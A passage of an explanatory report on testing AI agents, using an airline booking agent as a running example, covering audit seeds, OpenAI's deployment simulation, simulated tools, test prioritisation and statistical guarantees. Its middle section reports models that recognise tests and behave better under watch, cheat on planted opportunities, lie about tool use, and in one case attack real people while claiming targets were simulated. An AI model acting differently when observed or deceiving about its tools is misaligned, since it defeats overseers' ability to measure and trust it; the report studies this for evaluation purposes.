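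General seeds may also have little relevance to a particular agent. For one set of experiments on coding agents, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used only the 12 best-fitting of Petri's 181 seeds, plus a reworded copy of each. An airline would have to write most of its own seeds, starting from its list of failure modes and the complaints it receives. Anthropic suggests trying draft seeds on older models that misbehave more readily. If those models pass, the seed may offer little opportunity to fail, and a pass by the new agent would be weak evidence that it behaves well.

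Good seeds don't make up for a weak auditor. *ANCHOR* (2026) compared Petri with its own auditor, which tests agents that carry out real commands. On Claude Haiku 4.5, Petri's harm score was 13.0 and *ANCHOR*'s was 82.1. Petri's score was still only 12.9 when it had the same tasks and role-play instructions and a stronger auditor model, and the target still refused 83% of the time. *ANCHOR* attributes the remaining gap to its specially trained auditor and the software around it. But the tools in its tests were also real, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) adds that an auditor's results can depend on the background information it receives. An audit that finds no failures therefore shows only that one auditor with one set of seeds found none, and it doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate in use.

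### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, published in June 2026, starts from what users have already asked. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
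3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the instructions for grading each kind, and use its frequency in the replies as the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results.

The first step picks conversations at random, rather than only those that upset users, so the sample resembles ordinary use. The share of bad replies therefore directly estimates how often they will occur.

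Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They removed identifying information and kept only conversations from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out business customers and conversations with attachments, so the forecasts do not cover those uses. They used a GPT-5 grader to check the last reply of each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence, and the other nine included inventing facts and lying about tools.

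Testing one reply at a time keeps costs low, but it leaves out the user's reaction to the new reply. If the booking agent asked a confusing question, the replay would end before the passenger misunderstood it. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating further turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. That result may not hold for an agent whose mistakes build up over twelve tool calls.

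### How accurate the forecasts were

The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

The main comparison was with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real requests that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Both methods covered nine kinds of harmful content across three releases. In 13 of these 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7. Deployment Simulation's one error was predicting a decrease in sexual content with GPT-5.2, when the rate actually increased. Its predictions were correct in all four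 cases from GPT-5.4, the only release for which the team had fixed the forecasts before seeing the outcomes.

The simulation was right in 20 of the 27 cases. By the published rates, it forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 cases and was right about the direction in 10 of them. This second result is still good, and it is more useful before a release because a developer reading a forecast does not yet know whether the real change will be large.

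The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times, which means that a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. But for many kinds of misbehaviour, a developer could do as well by assuming that the new model would behave like the last one. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4:

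| Misbehaviour | Last model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

To compare the two sets of predictions, the team had registered a score that measures how surprising the outcome is under each forecast. If the forecast rate is p and graders find K cases in N replies, then

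score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better. For calculator hacking, the simulation scored about 0.0039 and "no change" about 0.0033. The simulation had the lower score for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average was slightly worse. Chance alone would produce a result at least as favourable to the simulation about 66% of the time, so the test does not support the claim that the simulation beats "no change".

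The average depends mostly on three rows of the table. The simulation would have beaten the "no change" prediction if inventing facts and calculator hacking were left out. If lying about tools were left out instead, it would have lost by about two and a half times as much. Williams and colleagues also compared the two on only the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation came closer to the real rate in eight. Predicting "no change" is hard to beat when little changes, but a developer can never use it to spot a new problem.

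Williams and colleagues also found two mistakes in the figures for the competing predictions. One was a copying error that had set the last model's rate of invented facts at 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting the mistakes made the simulation look worse in both comparisons. The simulation still beat Challenging Prompts on average, with a p-value of 0.047, but they do not treat this as confirmation because they found and corrected the mistakes after seeing the outcomes.

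### Why the largest errors occurred

Calculator hacking means using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. It was 21 times as common as forecast, and the forecast also got the direction wrong. An airline that planned its staffing or safeguards around a forecast that far off would be badly unprepared.

To find the cause, the team had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own period of use. The users and the model were the same as in real use, so any remaining gap came from the test environment. The team also compared GPT-5.4's replies to those conversations with its replies to the older ones, to isolate the effect of changes in what users asked. The test environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched the real one perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

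Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was running the model through different software from what ChatGPT uses. They have since changed this, but only forecasts for later models can show whether the large errors have gone. The booking agent could have the same problem if the test copy used a different time limit for tool calls or a slightly older set of fare rules. The airline can check this cheaply by replaying last week's requests with last week's agent and comparing the failure rate with the one recorded last week. The two should match.

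Misbehaviour rates also depend on what users ask. They often varied more from week to week for one model than between successive models, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during those weeks. The team now thinks it should have used only the most recent conversations. For an airline, requests from a quiet month would be a poor guide to how an agent would behave during a week of storms.

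An automatic search of the simulated replies for new kinds of misbehaviour would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before that model's release. This is encouraging because nobody had thought to test for it, but it is a single example found in hindsight. With GPT-5.4, the team searched about 700,000 real conversations and found nothing new. They calculated that this rules out new kinds of misbehaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000 conversations. At that rate, the sample should contain about 20 examples, and would contain fewer than ten only 0.5% of the time. The calculation assumes that the search never misses anything that appears ten times or more.

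### Simulating the tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the agent uses tools. Suppose a passenger asked last month to move to the 18:00 flight. The flight has since left and the booking has changed, so the tool that reads bookings would now return the wrong information for the replay. Letting an untested agent use the live systems could also cause the failures the airline wants to prevent.

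Williams and colleagues instead had a language model write the tools' replies. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to an agent based on GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as the new model. The simulator could use four sources:

- the original run, so that an identical call could get an identical reply
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
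- a database of past tool calls and their replies
- read-only access to network services

Another model then saw a real and a simulated run and had to pick the real one. When the simulation used none of these sources, the model picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the simulation used all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to those in the real runs.

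A simulator could return a realistic but false reply, such as a fare of $210 when the real one was $180, and the agent would then pass or fail for the wrong reason. The original run also helps least when the new agent takes different steps, which is where its behaviour is most likely to have changed. For the booking agent, it would be safer to take fares and bookings from a saved copy of the database and use a language model only for replies the copy cannot supply. The simulator should also keep the time-outs from the original run, because unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave.

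### When a model recognises a test

Both methods assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. If the agent recognises that it is being tested, it may behave differently, and the measured failure rate would then apply only to tests.

Suppose the booking agent overcharges in 4% of cases when it believes they are real and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it recognises 20% of the tests, the measured rate is 3.4%. A new version that behaves the same way but recognises 90% of the tests would have a measured rate of 1.3%. The airline would think it had removed most of the overcharging, but the agent would still overcharge passengers in 4% of cases.

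Some of the evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour comes from work on its internal activations. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals for fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being in a test less often and misbehaved more.

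Recognizing a test does not always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially. A false description had the opposite effect to a true one. A model may therefore fail a test because it has guessed wrong about what the test measures.

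This may explain a result that seems to conflict with theirs. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7%. The line revealed both that the task was a test and what the test measured. The same line made little difference to the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took only a few days, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

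An airline can run the same comparison on its own agent. A large change in the results would show that they depend on whether the agent identifies the situation as a test. If the results don't change, they are harder to interpret, because the agent may have identified the test before reading the extra line.

### Making tests harder to recognise

*Petri 2.0* separates two kinds of clue that a scenario is a test. Some come from careless simulation, such as a user who behaves implausibly or tools that contradict each other, and testers can remove them. Others come from the scenario itself, since a seed about misusing secret documents has to give the target secret documents, even if that looks suspicious.

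To remove the avoidable clues, Anthropic rewrote the seeds with more concrete details and added a classifier that makes the auditor revise unrealistic messages before the target sees them. On Claude models, the new seeds alone reduced recognition of being tested by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. With the combined reduction, a model that had mentioned being in a test in 40% of transcripts would still do so in about 21%. These figures count only recognition the model stated. In the current version of Petri, the realism filter is off by default.

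To make the tests more realistic, Anthropic had moved the opportunities to misbehave later in the conversation and surrounded them with ordinary material. Some targets never noticed these opportunities, which partly explains why their scores for taking drastic action on their own fell. Testers should leave out runs where the agent did not reach the opportunity, just as they should leave out runs where an injected fault never takes effect.

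Deployment Simulation avoids most clues because real users wrote the messages. Williams and colleagues measured this by asking separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether a conversation was a test. They also counted how often the model's own reasoning discussed how someone might be checking or grading it:

| Source of the conversation | Judged to be a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
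| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for secretly working against instructions | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for gaming the grading | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a set of coding tasks | 100% | 29% |

Many of the real conversations that looked like tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The close match between the first two rows is strong evidence that replaying chats adds few clues that the conversation is a test, at least for GPT-5.2. A more capable model might detect differences that GPT-5.2 did not.

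Current models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) on December 2. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs in one test before its release. A model can consider this without acting on it, so the 96% figure does not show how inaccurate the results were.

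Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring the effect of evaluation awareness. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, a judge with access to readings of the model's internal activity linked the model's awareness of the test to a specific choice. The share was 32–36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic did not report whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much, so nobody can correct the scores for them.

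Testers should not ignore a failure just because the model said its surroundings were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an AISI security test in which the model tried to attack real people outside the exercise. In reconstructions of the incident, it often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem, whatever the model says about simulation. The airline should do the same if its agent makes a wrong charge and explains that the passenger seemed fictional.

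### Rare harms and ordinary frequencies

AI auditors are better than replay for finding rare, severe failures, because they can create the dangerous situation directly. Suppose the booking agent would reveal another passenger's address to someone posing as a police officer, and one request in 10 million is like this. At 100,000 requests a day, the agent would receive one about every 100 days. A replay of a million past requests has only about a 10% chance of including one, but an auditor can create the situation in every audit from a single seed.

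Replayed conversations are better for measuring how often ordinary failures happen. If the agent misstates a policy in 1 reply in 1,000, replaying 10,000 random requests should produce about ten examples. At ten cents per replay, this costs $1,000 and estimates the failure rate with a relative error of about 32%. OpenAI says its own replays cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Extreme-value forecasts can extrapolate to rarer behaviours, with wider margins of error.

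Replay requires past conversations, which outside testers usually lack. Williams and colleagues tried using WildChat instead, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to their release. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in about 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat would probably be a worse substitute for testing a new airline agent, since few general chats involve changing a flight. Past emails to the airline's human staff would be closer to what the agent will face.

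Testers can also use what they find with one method to design tests for the other. If an audit shows that the agent reveals addresses, the airline can write a grader for that failure and look for it in replayed conversations. If a replay turns up unexpected behaviour, as it would have with calculator hacking, a tester can write a seed to explore how bad the behaviour gets under pressure.

Running either method on single conversations doesn't show how an agent changes itself. To test that, the airline can start from a saved procedure, replay a week of requests in order, and let the agent revise the procedure after each one, saving every version. It can then run the same audits on the first and last versions. If the agent gives in to passengers more easily with the last version, the week's revisions are the likely cause, and auditing the versions in between will show where the change began.

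## Choosing which tests to run first and which to repeat after a change

An airline cannot afford to audit every version of the procedure its agent writes in a week, so it has to decide which tests to run first, which to repeat when the procedure changes, and when another test is no longer worth its cost.

### Ranking tests by risk and cost

A test is worth more if the system is likely to fail it, if the failure would do a lot of harm, and if the test is cheap. One formula combines the three:

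priority = probability of failure × severity ÷ cost

Severity is the harm, in dollars, that the failure would cause if it reached passengers. The result is the expected harm avoided per dollar of testing, assuming the test reveals the failure and the airline fixes it. Unlike an FMEA priority number, it is calculated by multiplying estimated quantities instead of ranks.

Suppose the airline has $70 and five candidate tests:

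| Test | Chance of failure | Harm | Expected harm | Cost | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A charge succeeds but the tool reports a time-out | 10% | $30,000 | $3,000 | $20 | 150 |
| Someone posing as a police officer asks for an address | 1% | $500,000 | $5,000 | $40 | 125 |
| The fare is a week old | 20% | $5,000 | $1,000 | $10 | 100 |
| The agent handles a long series of requests and rewrites its procedure | 10% | $60,000 | $6,000 | $70 | 86 |
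| A passenger switches language halfway | 50% | $200 | $100 | $10 | 10 |

The budget pays for the top three tests, which together cover $9,000 of expected harm. The long series covers $6,000, more than any other single test, but it would use the whole budget. The language test ranks last, even though it is the most likely to fail.

Working down the list does not always give the best set. With $110, a tester would run the top three tests, skip the long series because the remaining money would not cover it, and add the language test, for a total coverage of $9,100. Running just the police test and the long series would cost exactly $110 and cover $11,000. The shortfall matters less when each test takes only a small part of the budget.

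Poor estimates are a bigger problem. If the chance that the agent reveals the address is below 0.4% instead of 1%, the airline should spend its $70 on the long series. Nobody can tell 0.4% from 1% by intuition, so testers should take probabilities from data where they can, such as failure records or the failures of other models, which *M3-Test* used to order its tests. They should also recalculate after each result, because an agent that fails one time-out test is probably more likely to fail the others.

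### Why some tests should be random

A ranking assigns a near-zero probability to any failure mode that nobody suspects, so the tester never runs the test that would correct the estimate. Suppose the agent mishandles passengers with two surnames, who make 1% of requests. A tester could run thousands of payment tests on passengers with one surname and never discover the problem. A random sample of 300 requests has a 95% chance of including at least one passenger with two surnames.

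The right share of the budget for random tests depends on how much the tester trusts the estimates, so no formula can set it. A fifth of a $150 budget would pay for those 300 runs, which would also give an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate.

### Choosing tests by uncertainty or diversity

Testers can also use the model's uncertainty to choose tests. In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) took earlier research on image models and repeated it with 17 language models trained to classify code. The models had to recognise pieces of code that do the same thing, identify maintenance problems that developers had admitted to, and find security flaws. The right answers were already known, so the researchers could count the failures in any set of 200 tests. They repeated each selection 30 times.

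| Choice of 200 tests | Matching code | Maintenance problems | Security flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 41 failures | 80 failures | 77 failures |
| Uncertainty (DeepEST) | 76 failures | 102 failures | 95 failures |
| Diversity (KCenterHT) | 42 failures | 80 failures | 76 failures |

This version of DeepEST favours inputs on which the model has low confidence and mixes in some random choices. It found 23–88% more failures than random testing. KCenterHT, which groups inputs by confidence and draws at random from each group, found no more failures than random testing. The groups differ only in the model's confidence, so this comparison doesn't test whether choosing inputs that differ in content would find more failures.

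The ranking reverses when the goal is to estimate accuracy. KCenterHT's typical error was 1.9–3.1 percentage points, random testing's was 2.5–3.4, and DeepEST's was 5.6–8.5, even though DeepEST corrects its estimate for its uneven choice of inputs.

Confidence was not always the best guide either. On maintenance problems, a method that used the model's internal activations to select inputs resembling examples from another category found 126 failures.

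Failures were common in all three tasks, so these gains may not apply to rare failures. An agent that makes twelve tool calls also has no single confidence score. The airline could instead run each request three times and have people check those with differing outcomes. This reduces the amount of checking but not the number of runs, because the agent must handle every candidate request first. Running 2,000 requests three times costs $600, which makes sense if paying a person to check each one would cost $2, but not if a program can judge them for free.

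### Starting from near misses

A run that passed can show where to look next. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, built a tool called Foresee that searches simulated drives without a collision for moments that nearly caused one. It works in four steps:

1. Record the positions and movements of everyone near the car during the drive.
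2. Predict which of them would cross or come close to the car's path if its speed or direction changed slightly, and rank those moments by risk.
3. Cut out a clip of about ten seconds around each of the riskiest moments, up to four per drive.
4. Run four variations of each clip, in which the nearest road user has a different vehicle or steering angle.

The researchers compared Foresee with random moments and with SelfOracle, an earlier predictor. SelfOracle learns to reconstruct ordinary camera images and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of danger. The table shows the average number of collisions over three repetitions, for two driving systems:

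| Choice of moments | InterFuser | Transfuser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.7 | 20.7 | 53.3 |
| SelfOracle | 65.0 | 23.3 | 88.3 |
| Foresee | 93.7 | 28.3 | 122.0 |

Foresee found 129% more collisions than random choice and 38% more than SelfOracle. Most of the gain came from InterFuser. With Transfuser, the advantage over random choice was very small compared with the variation in the results.

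Predicting paths mattered more than measuring proximity. A simpler rule that selected moments when other road users came within a set distance led to only 30 collisions with InterFuser, about as many as random selection. With Transfuser, the rule led to 34 collisions, slightly more than Foresee, but required examining 384 moments compared with Foresee's 179.

Naziri and Stocco also tested every second of the InterFuser drives. This took 66.5 hours and produced 233 collisions, while Foresee produced 94 in 6.4 hours. Foresee is the better choice when testing time is short, though it may miss more than half of what a full search would find. Some collisions may also be poor evidence about the driving software, because the steering changes were random across the simulator's whole range and could make another car swerve into the one under test, leaving it no way to avoid a crash.

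If the booking agent only just meets the limit on the age of a fare, the tester could restore the case to the point just before the passenger's last reply and try slightly longer delays, without repeating the earlier steps.

### Retesting after a change

After the airline changes the agent, some old test results no longer apply. Repeating every test is safest but often expensive. Regression testing checks whether things that used to work still do, and testers can limit its cost by tracing what a change could affect. To do this, they need a table that links each requirement to the tests that check it and to the parts of the system it depends on.

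Suppose the airline has 2,000 tests, which together cost $200 to run. It adds a line to the procedure that waives the change fee after a death in the family. The table links this line to requirements about fees, refunds and messages that mention a price, and those requirements have 240 tests in total. The tester runs those 240, plus 300 chosen at random from the other 1,760, which costs $54.

The random tests check whether the tracing missed anything. In ordinary software, a program can often trace which functions call the changed one. But a language model processes its whole procedure at once, so a line about bereavement could also make the model more lenient about missed deadlines. If none of the 300 tests newly fails, then by the 3/n rule the change probably broke fewer than about 1% of the tests thought to be unaffected. If one fails because of the change, the tracing missed a connection,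 and the tester should run the full set.

After a change, the important number is how many tests that used to pass now fail. The overall pass rate can hide these failures. If 20 tests newly fail and 20 others newly pass, the rate stays the same, but passengers could face 20 new problems.

Some reversals between pass and fail happen by chance, so the tester should repeat each new failure several times on both versions before blaming the change. It also helps to compare the number of new failures with the number of new passes, which should be about equal if the change made no difference overall. In that case, 12 or more of 16 reversals would be new failures only about 4% of the time.

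### When the agent rewrites its own procedure

If the airline handles 100,000 requests a day and spends $54 on retesting after each one, retesting will cost $5.4 million a day. It makes more sense to let the agent write its revisions in a draft while passengers deal with the last approved version. Once a day, a program can compare the draft with the approved version, look up the affected requirements and run the retests. However, a useful correction may wait a day before it helps anyone.

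If the draft fails, the tester can test the version from halfway through the day and keep halving the range. This finds the responsible revision among 100,000 in about 17 steps, provided the fault stays in the procedure once it appears.

Comparing each draft only with the previous day's version can miss a slow decline. If 20 drafts each raise the failure rate by 0.1 percentage points, the total rise is two percentage points, but each draft adds only about half a failure to 540 tests. The airline should also compare each draft with an older, thoroughly tested version.

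Successes can also lead to revisions. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes language models that summarise their successes and reuse them as skills. A shortcut that worked once needs the same retests as a correction, even though nobody has complained about it.

The adaptation logic that writes the revisions needs tests too. *A Testing Scheme for Self-Adaptive Software Systems with Architectural Runtime Models* (Hänsel, Vogel and Giese, 2018) proposes testing its steps individually first. In the paper's example, when an online marketplace loses a component, the analysis step must mark the component as missing and the planning step must put it back. Engineers then connect the two steps and simulate everything around them, which can reveal errors that build up over many rounds. Later they run the same checks on the live system. The booking agent's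 testers could give the adaptation logic one complaint and inspect the revision, then run a series of simulated cases, and finally check the revisions it writes in real use.

### Limits, live tests and staged licences

An airline can make retesting easier by limiting what the agent may change. It might allow the agent to reword messages and reorder questions, but not to delete the fare check, alter a fee or contact a new department. A program outside the agent should enforce these limits, since an agent that can rewrite its own rules might rewrite the limits too. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers of medical devices with AI get advance approval for a plan that states which changes they intend to make and how they will test them.

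Tight limits on what the agent can change can leave few enough versions to test them all. If the agent may only switch five optional instructions on or off, there are 32 possible versions of its procedure. Running 300 random cases on each would cost $960, and the airline would have evidence about every version before the agent used it.

With looser limits, testing has to continue during use. Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues argue in *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2019) that people and the system should keep producing new evidence for as long as the system runs. Among other things, they require that this evidence be ready before the system does anything the old evidence doesn't cover, and that collecting it not disturb normal service. The airline can meet both requirements by sending copies of live requests to the draft version, whose tools are disconnected from the real booking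 system and card processor. The live version serves the passenger, and a program compares what it did with what the draft would have done.

Tate and colleagues illustrate staged licences with a drone that plans its own flights. It might first receive a licence for light winds over flat ground. The next licence would allow either stronger winds or obstacles, but not both, and only the last would allow general use. The middle stage makes sense because wind and obstacles are most dangerous together, since a drone blown off course can hit a tree. Each licence is based on explicit claims about what the system will do, evidence for each claim, and an argument connecting the evidence to the claims. The framework also includes monitoring during use and periodic recertification of systems that learn.

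Stages can also limit how many passengers a hidden fault affects. Suppose the agent starts with 1,000 requests a day, and people check every outcome and find no failures in three days. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, so moving to 10,000 requests a day risks at most about ten failures a day. Three days without a failure at that level lower the limit to about 1 in 10,000, so full service at 100,000 requests a day also risks at most about ten. The calculation requires a fixed procedure and the same mix of requests at every stage. If the first stage covers only adults travelling alone, it provides little evidence about families.

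### A guarantee about the worst runs

The 3/n rule requires a clear line between passing and failing, but some results, such as how many attempts a server needs to complete a request, have no natural line. *Testing Self-Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics* (Mandrioli and Maggio, 2021) applies scenario theory, a method developed for designing control systems, to such results. In the simplest case, after 688 independent random runs, a tester can say with 99.9% confidence that at most 1% of future runs will be worse than the worst one seen.

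To see why, imagine sorting every possible run from best to worst and marking off the worst 1%. If at least one test falls in that group, the worst test is at least as bad as the group's boundary, so no more than 1% of future runs can be worse. The claim can be wrong only if every test misses the group, which happens with probability 0.99ⁿ. This is the formula for a series of clean runs, with "worse than the worst seen" in place of "failure". For any share ε and any chance β of being wrong, it becomes

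(1 − ε)ⁿ = β

With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, n is ln 0.001 / ln 0.99, or 687.3, which rounds up to 688.

The guarantee holds whatever the distribution of results. Fitting a curve to the highest results instead requires an arbitrary choice of how many to use. For one of their systems, Mandrioli and Maggio estimated the chance of exceeding a certain level as 0.92% using the 100 highest results and 0.37% using the 25 highest.

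They tested three adaptive systems:

| System | Runs | Worst average in a run | Future runs that may be worse | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-care service that chooses between unreliable providers | 500 | 2.081 attempts per request | 2% | 99.996% |
| Video encoder that adjusts its compression | 160 | 35,191 bytes per frame above the target | 3% | 99.2% |
| City traffic system that reroutes cars | 300 | Trips 3.02 times as long as on empty roads | 3% | 99.99% |

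The worst home-care result appeared in run 226. Stopping after 250 runs would have given the same limit, but with 99.4% confidence.

For the video encoder, they compared four adaptation strategies, and the table shows one that learns by trial and error. They set limits on both frame size and loss of image quality. The 99.2% applies to each limit separately. For both limits to hold together in 97% of future videos, the formula must also allow for the case in which exactly one test falls in the worst 3%:

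β = (1 − ε)ⁿ + nε(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹

This gives a confidence of about 95%.

The videos also show why the random runs must resemble real use. Without the 1080p videos, the strategy's worst size error would have been 25,153 bytes instead of 35,191, even though the tests also included lower and higher resolutions.

In the traffic simulation, the worst result without adaptation was 3.06, and Mandrioli and Maggio conclude that the adaptation brought no relevant benefit. The guarantee is too weak to support that conclusion, because two systems can have similar worst runs and still differ in most other runs. A comparison of averages would be better evidence.

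The guarantee no longer holds if the adaptation changes, because the new version has its own worst 1%, which the old runs may never have reached. In the traffic simulation, even changing the road map or the interval between adaptations would require new tests. Live runs can also break the independence condition when one affects the next, so Mandrioli and Maggio suggest leaving a delay between them.

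The guarantee still holds if the agent changes during a run, so the booking agent's tester can count a series of 100 requests as one run. Each series must start from the same saved procedure, which the agent can then revise during the series. At ten cents a request, 688 such runs cost $6,880. If the worst run had two wrong charges, the airline could say that at most 1% of future series would have more than two. It would have to restore the saved procedure after every 100 requests, because the tests don't cover what happens after that. The tests also don't limit how many wrong charges the series in that 1% could have.

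### When to stop

Another test is worth running if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost. To calculate this for one suspected failure mode, multiply three quantities:

expected saving = chance the fault exists × chance one test reveals it × harm if it goes into service

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent has a fault that overcharges one passenger in 1,000 by $120. If the airline took ten days to notice, the agent would handle a million requests in that time and overcharge 1,000 passengers by a total of $120,000. The first random test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the fault (0.1 × 0.001), so it saves passengers $12 on average and costs ten cents.

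The odds that the fault exists start at 1 to 9, and each clean test multiplies them by 0.999. After about 4,900 clean tests, which cost $490, the probability that the fault exists is about 0.08% and the expected harm is about $100. The next test would reduce that harm by a thousandth, or about ten cents. The airline should stop there, because the test itself costs ten cents.

The same rule shows when random testing is the wrong method. If a fault with the same 10% chance of existing affected only one passenger in 100,000, the harm over those ten days would be $1,200, and a random test would save about a tenth of a cent. If each failure cost $1 million instead, a random test would save $10, but creating the dangerous situation directly would save far more. For faults nobody has thought of, testers can estimate the chance of finding something new from the kinds of failure they have seen only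 once.

The airline pays for the tests, but passengers bear much of the harm, so the airline should count their losses in full, including those it would never have to refund. Otherwise it will stop testing too early. For the most serious failures, it makes sense to set a maximum acceptable failure rate first and use the stopping rule only for tests beyond those needed to show that the system meets it.

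A revision can make testing worthwhile again. If a new procedure has a 1% chance of introducing the $120 fault, the rule requires about 2,500 more clean tests, which cost $250. The airline should include that in the cost of the revision, and keep the old procedure if the improvement is worth less.
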